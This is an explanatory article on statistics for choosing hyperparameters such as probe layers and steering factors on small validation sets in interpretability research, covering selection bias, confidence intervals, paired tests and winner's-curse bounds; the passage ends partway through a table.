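# Hyperparameter selection on small validation sets in interpretability evaluations

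## What is tuned in an interpretability evaluation, and on which examples

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Most of its methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that theory does not determine, so researchers try many values, score each one on a set of labelled examples, and keep the best. This set can be very small, with fifty examples in some studies and five in others, so the scores depend partly on luck.

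A researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer language model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. She trains a small classifier on the model's internal state at each layer and scores all 32 classifiers on the same 50 statements. The classifier at layer 14 gets 45 right, more than any other, and her paper reports that layer 14 separates truth from falsehood with 90% accuracy. Because she used the same 50 statements to choose the layer and to measure its accuracy, part of layer 14's lead may come from chance in which statements she used. If so, it would score lower on new statements, and another layer may be better.

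### Activations, probes, steering vectors and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a list of numbers called activations, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the parts of a layer as reading from a running total, the residual stream, and adding their outputs back to it. When researchers say they work "at layer 14", they usually mean the residual stream as it leaves that layer.

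A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as "true" or "false", from the activations at one place in the model. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the activations by a list of weights, add up the results and compare the sum with a cut-off. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained two kinds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers. Logistic regression learns the weights that best separate the two classes. A difference-of-means probe sets its weights to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones, which requires no learning. A high score shows that a simple classifier can find the information in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

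A steering vector changes a model's behaviour while the model runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest recipe, which starts from N pairs of texts that share a prompt and differ in one behaviour, such as flattering the user. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations at some layer for the texts with and without the behaviour, the steering vector is the average difference over all pairs, v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻). The experimenter then replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the steering factor. A positive factor pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative one pushes it away, and a very large one tends to turn the output into nonsense.

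A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and of the connections between them, that researchers credit with carrying out a task. One much-studied task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, an experimenter lets it run normally and overwrites everything outside it with the activations that the model would have had on a different input, for instance the same sentence with another name. Faithfulness measures how much of the original behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, define it as

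f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two competing answers, C is the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component overwritten. A circuit with f = 0 recovers nothing, and one with f = 1 reproduces the gap of the full model.

### What the experimenter has to choose

A setting, or configuration, is a complete set of the values that the experimenter fixes by hand, such as layer 14 with regularisation 0.1. A sweep scores many settings on the same examples.

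The experimenter chooses a probe's layer, token position and regularisation strength. For the token position, the experimenter can use the last token's activations, average over all tokens, or let the probe learn which tokens to weight. Regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps a probe from fitting quirks of its training examples. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how early a model's activations reveal the events of a story, tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for every probe. Some probes also depend on a random seed, the number that fixes the starting point of training. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) trained probes from seven seeds at each candidate layer and picked the layer with the best average.

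Researchers usually rank probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUROC). It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy because accuracy needs a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits both of their probe types. With 25 positive and 25 negative examples, the AUC compares 625 pairs, but those pairs reuse the same 50 examples, so the AUC is less reliable than it would be with 625 independent comparisons.

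Steering requires choosing a factor and a layer, which need not be the layer where a probe works best. Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers and five factors (1, 2, 3, 5 and 10), or 110 settings for every behaviour. Many other choices are less visible. The appendix of *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) lists 14 hyperparameters for a single steering pipeline, including the number of text pairs, the rule for matching them, the token position and the length of the generated text. The experimenters fixed most of these at standard values from earlier work or at values that suited their design. This shortens the sweep, but a standard value may itself have been chosen in someone else's sweep on similar data.

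For circuits, the experimenter chooses a rule for scoring each component's importance, a threshold above which a component is kept (or, equivalently, a target size), and a way of overwriting the rest. Makou and colleagues warn that the way of overwriting can change which circuit a method recovers for the same model and task. The number of examples and the seed also matter. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, defaults to 256 examples for finding the circuit, 256 others for evaluating it, a sparsity of 0.3 and the seed 42. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single circuit size by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the network to all of it, and scoring each method by the area under the resulting curve. The experimenter still has to choose the scoring rule and the way of overwriting.

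### Training, validation and test sets

Good practice is to divide the labelled examples into three sets. The experimenter uses the training set to fit the probe's weights or to supply the pairs for the steering vector, then scores the competing settings on the validation set and picks the best. The test set stays untouched until that choice is final and then gives an estimate of how well the chosen setting works. For their multiple-choice experiments, Hundia and colleagues used 300 examples for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Mueller and colleagues also split the test data into a public part, for quick experiments, and a private part that researchers can reach only by submitting their results to a server. They did this because a test set becomes a validation set once a researcher changes the method in response to a test score.

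Using the same examples for two purposes can bias an evaluation. Ranking settings on the training examples favours the probe that memorises best. Publishing the winning setting's validation score tends to overstate its performance, because the setting may have won partly by luck on those examples. The 90% figure for layer 14 has this flaw. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on models of brain recordings, reports that choosing the probed layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average.

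The overlap is explicit in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), whose main results show, for each model, the layer with the highest AUC on the held-out data itself. The paper calls this number a descriptive maximum and advises practitioners to choose the layer on a small separate set. The overlap is easier to miss in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), where the experimenters tuned the layer and factor on five questions from the same pool they used to build the contrasting pairs.

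In this literature, a "calibration set" or "development set" is usually a validation set. *UNBIND* (2026), a method that steers a model away from code it should forget, sets aside 60 rows of that code for "calibration" and uses them to pick among 28 combinations of threshold and strength at each layer. In other papers, calibration means whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it trains "calibration probes", and it tunes the regularisation of those probes on a validation set.

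### Why the validation sets are small

Interpretability evaluations are short of labelled examples that differ in the behaviour under study and in little else. To get such examples for deception, Bajwa and Poesio started with 306 true facts. They placed each fact after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, and cut off its last five words so that the sentence could still end either way. They gave the probe only what remained of the fact, because the instruction gives the label away. Sets built from written scenarios can be smaller still. One of their test sets has 54 examples, an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios.

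Some behaviours are also rare or hard to recognise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that plays a liar on request may only be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true, making its false statement sincere. They discuss workarounds, such as training models to deceive on purpose, and judge them useful but insufficient on their own. If they are right, adding more of the same doubtful examples would make a detector's score less noisy but would not make it a better measure of strategic deception.

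When one class is rare, a validation set can be impossible to score. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that operate software tools, chose a layer by how well its probe separated unsafe responses from the rest. To see how much the result varied, the study re-drew the validation set at random 10,000 times. In one case, 3,491 of the re-drawn sets contained only one of the two classes, so the score was undefined.

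In steering evaluations, grading takes the most work, because a person or a language model judge has to grade every response at every setting. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark with 500 concepts to steer towards, tried 14 factors on ten instructions per concept. That makes 140 responses per concept and 70,000 for one steering method at one layer, each graded on three scales. They used five of the ten instructions to choose the factor and the other five to score it, which keeps selection separate from scoring but leaves five instructions for each. The judge also introduces error. Bajwa and Poesio averaged 24 graded responses for each steering direction and factor, and list as a limitation that nobody had checked the judge against human raters.

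| Study | What the sweep chose | Settings compared | Examples behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio | Probe layer | 32 | Training pairs, with each fifth scored in turn |
| Hundia and colleagues, multiple choice | Steering layer and factor | 110 | 50 |
| Hundia and colleagues, free text | Steering layer and factor | 110 | 32 |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering factor, for each concept | 14 | 5 |
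| *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* | Steering layer and factor | 10, then up to 11 finer steps | 5 |

### Optimism and regret

Three numbers describe how a sweep turned out: the winner's validation score, the winner's test score, and the score that the best setting would have earned had anyone known which one it was. Suppose there are K settings. Write V(k) for the validation score of setting k, and μ(k) for its true score, the average it would reach on an unlimited supply of examples of the same kind. The sweep picks the winner w, the setting with the highest V. The best setting b is the one with the highest μ, and no experiment reveals it directly. Then

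optimism = V(w) − μ(w),

regret = μ(b) − μ(w).

Optimism is the amount by which the winner's validation score overstates its true performance, μ(w). Regret is the performance lost by choosing the wrong setting. The test score T(w) estimates μ(w), since the test examples were not used to choose w and their errors average out to zero.

In the opening example, V(w) is 0.90. Suppose that layer 14 would get 84% of new statements right and that layer 17, the best layer, would get 86%. The optimism is then 0.06 and the regret is 0.02. The published 90% exceeds the best layer's true accuracy by 0.04, the optimism minus the regret. A fresh test set would correct the published accuracy to about 84%, but the regret would stay the same because the researcher would still be using layer 14. Optimism can be negative if the validation set happens to be unusually hard for the winner, but regret is never below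 zero.

Statisticians separated these two problems well before interpretability researchers encountered them. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) points out that a score can be unbiased for each candidate individually and still be too high for the one selected. It also notes that a biased score can select perfectly if it ranks the candidates correctly. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) argues that, for selection, low variance in the score matters at least as much as lack of bias.

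The measured inflation from scoring a layer on the same data used to choose it ranges from negligible to serious. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 12 layers for facts about spelling, with 800 examples per task. The best layer's accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy they got by choosing the layer on separate data. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, nine of 12 models scored lower on test data than on the validation data used to choose their layer, and one lost 14% of its score.

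Regret is harder to measure, because it requires test scores for every setting, and the highest of those scores is itself inflated by chance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) avoids this inflation by finding the best layer on one held-out split and scoring it on another. A layer fixed in advance, a little before the middle of the model, came within 0.006 AUC of the best one for every model and concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports much worse results for two of its probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes did little better than chance on most evaluations. Moving one of them to layer 22 raised its score on one evaluation from 0.645 to 0.862 but cut it on another from 0.520 to 0.170. The true score μ, and therefore the regret, depends on which kind of example the experimenter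 cares about, and a validation set of one kind can lead to choosing a layer that is wrong for another.

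## How uncertain a score from a few examples is

When an experimenter fixes a setting in advance, the gap between its validation score V(k) and its true score μ(k) depends mainly on the number of examples. Statistical formulas estimate the likely size of this gap for a single accuracy or AUC and for the difference between two settings.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose that a probe would get a share p of all possible examples right. Give each example a score of 1 if the probe gets it right and 0 if not. The score on one example then averages p, and its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). If the examples are independent, meaning that the result on one gives no hint of the result on another, their variances add up, so the number of right answers among n examples has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which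 divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Halving the standard error (SE) takes four times as many examples, because SE is proportional to 1/√n. The true accuracy p is unknown, so the textbook method substitutes the measured accuracy p̂ when computing SE and reports the interval p̂ ± 1.96 SE. This interval should contain p for 95% of validation sets.

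| Examples | Standard error at p = 0.8 | Textbook 95% interval after a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.45 to 1.15 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With five examples, a probe whose true accuracy is 0.8 gets all five right 33% of the time and three or fewer right 26% of the time.

Some scores, such as a judge's grade for a steered response, are not simply right or wrong. Miller's (2024) statistical guide to language-model evaluations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates the standard error of their mean by dividing their standard deviation by √n. Circuits are also uncertain, because circuit-finding methods estimate each component's importance by averaging over a finite sample of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*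 that researchers seldom report this uncertainty.

### Why the textbook interval fails, and what to use instead

The upper limit of 1.15 in the first row of the table is impossible, but a worse problem occurs when a probe gets all five examples right. Then p̂ is 1, the estimated standard error is 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the nominal 95% interval from five examples contains it only 67% of the time.

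Larger samples do not reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the textbook interval's true coverage, the share of samples for which the interval contains the true value. For a true proportion of 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 examples, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. They attribute the error to two causes: the number of right answers must be a whole number, so coverage jumps as the sample size changes, and the distribution of that number is lopsided unless the true proportion is 0.5.

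For language-model evaluations, Miller recommends the textbook interval and considers the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, unnecessary for simple averages over many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the textbook interval for benchmarks with thousands of examples but show that on small ones it usually gives error bars that are far too narrow. Most validation sets in interpretability are small enough for their warning to apply.

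The Wilson interval avoids the worst of these problems. It tests every candidate value of p and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, computing the standard error from the candidate and not from p̂. With X right answers out of n and z = 1.96, this gives

centre = (X + z²/2) / (n + z²),

half-width = z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

For 16 right out of 20, the Wilson interval has centre 17.92/23.84 = 0.752 and half-width 0.168, so it runs from 0.58 to 0.92. The textbook interval, 0.62 to 0.98, has almost the same width but is too high. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative that gives 0.59 to 0.93 here. The Wilson interval still contains the true proportion less often than it should when that proportion is very close to 0 or 1.

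The Wilson interval for a perfect score on five examples is 0.57 to 1. For layer 14 in the opening example, with 45 right out of 50, it is 0.79 to 0.96, which includes the assumed true accuracy of 0.84. This interval is calculated as if the researcher had chosen layer 14 in advance, and doesn't account for the 31 other layers she tried.

### The standard error of an AUC

Because the comparisons behind an AUC reuse the same examples, one negative example with an unusually high score can spoil many of them at once. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, written for radiologists who compare imaging methods, allow for this overlap. If A is the true AUC, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, then

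SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋) ).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. If comparisons that share an example were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal A², and the formula would reduce to the one for accuracy with n₊n₋ examples. The real values depend on how the probe's scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They suggest the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which slightly overestimate the standard error when the AUC is 0.8 or more.

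For an AUC of 0.8 with 25 examples of each class, Q₁ = 0.667, Q₂ = 0.711 and A² = 0.64. The sum in the square brackets is 0.16 + 24 × 0.0267 + 24 × 0.0711 = 2.51. Dividing by 625 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.063, four times the 0.016 that 625 independent comparisons would give. This is close to the standard error of 0.057 for an accuracy of 0.8 on 50 examples, so AUC needs about as many examples as accuracy for similar precision.

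The standard error also depends on the balance between classes. With 50 examples split into five positives and 45 negatives, it rises to 0.12 for the same AUC. Evaluations of rare behaviours often have this kind of imbalance, and adding more negatives does little to reduce the standard error.

### Comparing two settings on the same examples

Separate error bars are a poor way to judge which of two settings in a sweep is better. Both probes are scored on the same statements, so an unusually hard batch lowers both scores and barely affects the difference between them. Only the statements on which the probes disagree give information about which is better, because a statement that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference.

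Suppose that layer 17 gets 42 of the 50 statements right, against 45 for layer 14. Both layers are right on 41 statements and wrong on four. Layer 14 alone is right on four, and layer 17 alone on one, so the evidence for layer 14 is a split of four to one. McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven. Five tosses come out at least four to one, in either direction, 38% of the time, so the six-point lead is weak evidence that layer 14 is better.

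At the usual 5% threshold, the exact form of the test needs a split of at least six to nothing, so with 50 examples a lead of less than 12 points never passes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact form misses real differences noticeably more often than a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. With mid-p, a four-to-one split has a p-value of 22% and a five-to-nothing split passes.

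If D is the rate of disagreement and δ the difference in accuracy, the standard error of the difference is

SE(δ) = √((D − δ²)/n).

Here D = 0.10 and δ = 0.06, so the standard error is 0.044. It would be 0.067 if the experimenter had scored each layer on a different 50 statements. Miller calls this reduction in error "free" because it needs no extra data, only a record of which examples each setting got right.

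The same quantities determine how many examples a comparison needs. The experimenter chooses a significance threshold, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²)]² / δ².

Detecting a five-point difference at 80% power between settings that disagree on 20% of examples takes n = [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444]² / 0.0025, or about 626 examples. It takes 312 if they disagree on 10%, and 940 if they disagree on 30%. Probes at neighbouring layers read nearly the same residual stream, so they probably disagree less often than probes far apart, and comparing them may take fewer examples. With the 50 validation examples that Hundia and colleagues used for their multiple-choice sweep, and 20% disagreement, the smallest detectable difference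 at the same power is about 17 points.

An underpowered comparison also exaggerates the differences it detects, because the observed difference often has to be larger than the true one to reach significance. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) simulated two models that agree on 90% of examples and differ by two points in accuracy. With 500 test examples, the significance test detected the difference only about a quarter of the time, and the significant differences were 1.9 times too large on average. With 2,000 examples, it detected the difference nearly 80% of the time, and the exaggeration fell to 1.1 times.

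Pairing also makes comparisons of AUCs more precise. Hanley and McNeil estimate that telling an AUC of 0.825 from one of 0.90 takes 176 positive and 176 negative cases for each method, assuming the two methods are tested on separate cases. Their follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses the correlation r between AUCs measured on the same cases to reduce the standard error of their difference. If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.063, the standard error of the difference is 0.063 × √(2 − 2r), which is 0.09 when r = 0 and 0.028 when r = 0.9.

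### What the formulas leave out

All these formulas treat the probe as fixed and the validation examples as independent. Repeating the whole study would also involve drawing a new training set and, for some probes, starting from a new random seed. The validation set may contain fewer independent examples than rows.

How much the training sample matters depends on its size. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, re-drew the data many times for five machine-learning tasks, retraining a model each time. On the three classification tasks, the spread in accuracy was close to what √(p(1 − p)/n) predicts from the test set alone, but those tasks had far more training data than a typical probe or steering vector. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) repeated its experiments with five seeds, each of which re-drew the fitting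 prompts and some other random choices but kept the evaluation prompts fixed. The average score of a map between models fitted on ten questions ranged from 14% to 65% across the five seeds. Another map, fitted on 16 prompts about refusal, ranged only from 99% to 108%, so a small training sample does not always make the score vary widely. One seed drew only positive reviews for its smallest sentiment subsets, which caused a bend in the results that no other seed reproduced.

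The random seed affects methods whose training starts from random weights or visits examples in random order. Bouthillier and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance as re-drawing the data. The seed matters more in other settings. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats the choice among 100 seeds as the main source of uncertainty in its probes' scores. In one comparison in *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which tests methods for explaining a model's predictions, the interval from repeated training was about six times as wide as the one from re-drawing the test images.

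Extra test examples cannot reveal how much a result varies between training runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that resampling the test questions shows how a result would change with different questions, but not with another training run. It therefore adds a term for the variance between seeds to its intervals. Adding variances gives only an approximate total, because Bouthillier and colleagues found that the sources of variance in their experiments were not independent.

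### Near-duplicate examples and the effective sample size

Experimenters often build examples from a template, changing a name or a city and keeping the rest. If a probe fails on one sentence from a template, it will probably fail on others, so five such sentences carry less information than five unrelated ones. Statisticians call a group of related examples a cluster and measure the similarity of results within clusters by the intracluster correlation, ICC. It is 0 when examples from the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always give the same result. For clusters of m examples, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

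design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. Suppose 50 validation statements come from ten templates with five statements each, and the ICC is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the effective sample size is about 17. For an accuracy of 0.8, the standard error is 0.098, compared with 0.057 for 50 independent statements. At an ICC of 1, the effective sample size would be ten.

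Miller measured the effect on benchmarks that ask several related questions about the same material. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that allows for clusters was 3.05 times the simple one, which treats every question as independent. The questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the number of clusters alone does not determine the correction.

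The correlation within a contrasting pair can instead be negative. For example, if a probe gives a high score to both the honest and the deceptive version of one of Bajwa and Poesio's scenarios, it gets one right and the other wrong. The simple formula can then overstate the error. Miller's method handles both positive and negative correlation because it estimates the correlation from the scores. For every two examples in the same cluster, it multiplies their distances from the overall mean and adds the products to the variance.

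Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Grading ten steered responses to each of five instructions does not give 50 independent examples, because the score still depends on which five instructions were chosen. Miller calculates that if every level of question difficulty is equally common, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

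A simple safeguard is to keep each cluster whole. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probing study, keeps all items from one question on the same side of every split between training and scoring. Otherwise the validation set could contain near-copies of the probe's training examples, which would make its score too high and its estimated uncertainty too low.

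## What happens when the best of many settings is picked

A researcher who sweeps 32 layers and reports the best one is reporting the highest of 32 noisy scores, which is usually high partly because of luck. Suppose every layer has a true accuracy of 0.70, so the choice of layer makes no difference, and the researcher scores all 32 on the same 50 independent examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065. A given layer has only an 8% chance of reaching 0.80, or 40 correct answers. If the layers make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of the 32 reaches 0.80 is 93%.

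### The expected score of the winner

With 50 examples, each score is roughly 0.70 + 0.065 Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The highest score is therefore roughly 0.70 plus 0.065 times the largest of the 32 draws.

The largest of K independent draws is below some value z only if every draw is below z. That has probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw is below z. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, Kφ(z)Φ(z)^(K−1), where φ is the bell curve itself, and averaging z over this density gives the expected maximum:

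e(K) = ∫ z K φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through the same derivation for decision-makers who choose the project with the highest estimated value. Numerical computation gives e(K) = 0.56 for two settings, 1.54 for ten, 2.07 for 32 and 2.51 for 100. The highest-scoring of the 32 layers therefore has an expected score of 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.065 = 0.83, although no layer's true accuracy is above 0.70. An exact calculation with whole numbers of right answers gives almost the same result, 0.828.

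The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of settings K, roughly like √(2 ln K) when K is large, so going from ten settings to 100 adds about one standard error. The standard error shrinks with 1/√n, where n is the number of validation examples, so a very small validation set inflates the winning score more than a very long sweep does. If 14 settings, the number Wu and colleagues tried for each concept, all have a true accuracy of 0.70 and are each scored right or wrong on five examples, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 92%. The normal formula gives an expected winning score of 1.05 here, which is impossible, so it doesn't work for sets this small.

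### Settings that make similar errors

Probes at different layers of one model tend to fail on the same statements, so their errors are not independent. A simple model splits each layer's error into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

Z(k) = √ρ S + √(1 − ρ) U(k),

where S and all the U(k) are independent standard normal draws, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two layers. The shared part S raises or lowers every score together. It has no effect on which layer wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the U(k) produce a winner, so the expected excess of the winning score over 0.70 is

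e(K) × SE × √(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.75 the last factor is ½, so the excess falls from 0.134 to 0.067 and the winner's expected score falls from 0.83 to 0.77.

A researcher can calculate the correlation ρ from how often two layers disagree. If both have true accuracy p, one is right and the other wrong on a share D = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of examples. For p = 0.70, layers with a correlation of 0.75 disagree on 10.5% of statements, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Substituting D into the formula gives an excess of e(K)√(D/(2n)), which a researcher can estimate from a record of which examples each layer got right.

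Neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones do, and similarity only between neighbours reduces the excess less than similarity among all layers. Suppose each run of four adjacent layers gives identical answers, while the eight runs are independent of each other. The sweep then contains eight different probes, e(8) is 1.42, and the winner's expected score is still 0.79. Similarity along a sweep does help, though. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* finds much less over-fitting when cross-validation chooses only how many variables to include, along a path where each model resembles the last, than when it searches freely over combinations of variables. Tuning a single regularisation strength is similar to choosing the number of variables along such a path.

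Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect with eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in sampling temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step. They recorded every configuration's answers to 4,000 questions, treated the accuracy on all 4,000 as the true one, and then simulated 20,000 small evaluations. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each configuration had its own eight questions, again 64 in total, the average gap was 18.9 points. The gap was larger with separate questions because each score rested on fewer questions and an easy or hard set no longer affected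 all the configurations together.

They also found that, across their datasets, the real inflation was typically 60% of what a normal model with the same correlations predicted when there were 16 questions in total, and 96% when there were 1,024. The prediction was furthest off when every candidate was more than 95% accurate, since a score cannot rise above 100%. For those candidates, with eight questions each, the normal model predicted inflation of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the real inflation was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

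### A worst-case guarantee

Calculating the expected maximum requires assumptions about how errors are distributed and correlated. Hoeffding's inequality is the starting point for a guarantee that doesn't need those assumptions. For one setting fixed in advance, whatever its accuracy, the probability that its score on n independent examples exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).

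The union bound extends this to a whole sweep. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of K settings is overstated by ε or more is at most K exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no setting's validation score exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε, and this includes the winner's. For K = 32 settings, n = 50 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln 640 / 100) = 0.254. If the winning layer scores 0.83, the bound therefore guarantees only that its true accuracy is above 0.57. Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 1,300 examples.

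| Settings tried | e(K) | Winner's expected score, independent errors | Winner's expected score, errors correlated at 0.75 | 95% limit on overstatement, any errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The table assumes 50 examples and a true accuracy of 0.70 for every setting, and in this case the limit is far too cautious. With 32 independent layers, the chance that any of them is overstated by 0.254 is about one in 7,000, whereas the guarantee allows for one in 20. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible accuracy, including 0.5, where scores vary most, and it overestimates the chance of large errors even there. The union bound adds up the 32 chances as if two layers could never both be overstated on the same examples.

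*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to measure how far their errors were from independent. Two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. A union bound that takes this similarity into account covers about four times as many models at the same precision. The ordinary bound was already generous for a test set of 50,000 images, where it allows 257,397 models while keeping every score within one percentage point of its true value, but it is far more restrictive for a set of fifty examples.

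The guarantee also holds only if the researcher fixes the list of settings before seeing any scores. Many sweeps break this condition by trying a few coarse values and then testing finer steps around the best one. Mania and colleagues note that an adaptive search can, in the worst case, inflate a score by an amount of order √(K/n), which grows much faster with K than √(ln K/n).

### Flat and peaked score curves

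When all 32 layers are equally good, the winner's optimism is 0.13 and its regret is zero, because no other layer would have been better. Regret occurs only when some settings are better than others and the noise is large enough to hide the difference.

For two settings, both quantities have simple formulas. Let δ be the difference between the two true scores and s the standard error of the difference between the measured ones. The worse setting wins with probability Φ(−δ/s), so

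expected regret = δ Φ(−δ/s),

expected optimism = s φ(δ/s).

The standard error of the difference between layers 14 and 17 in the earlier example was 0.044. If their true accuracies are equal, the expected optimism is 0.018 and the regret is 0. If they differ by 0.10, the sweep picks the wrong layer about 1% of the time, and the expected regret is 0.001. Regret is greatest in between, when the true gap δ is about three-quarters of the standard error s. Here that gap is 0.033, and the sweep picks the wrong layer 23% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.0075. Choosing between two settings on 50 shared examples therefore loses little accuracy on average, even when the choice is unreliable.

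A long sweep is more likely to pick the wrong setting because the best setting has more rivals. Suppose that one layer has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the other 31 have 0.70, with independent errors. On 50 examples, the highest score among the 31 weaker layers averages 0.83, above the best layer's expected score of 0.80. The best layer is selected only 31% of the time under the normal approximation, or 34% using binomial counts with ties broken at random.

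| True accuracies | Examples | Chance of picking the best layer | Winner's validation score | Winner's true score | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.70 | 50 | any layer is best | 0.834 | 0.700 | 0.134 | 0 |
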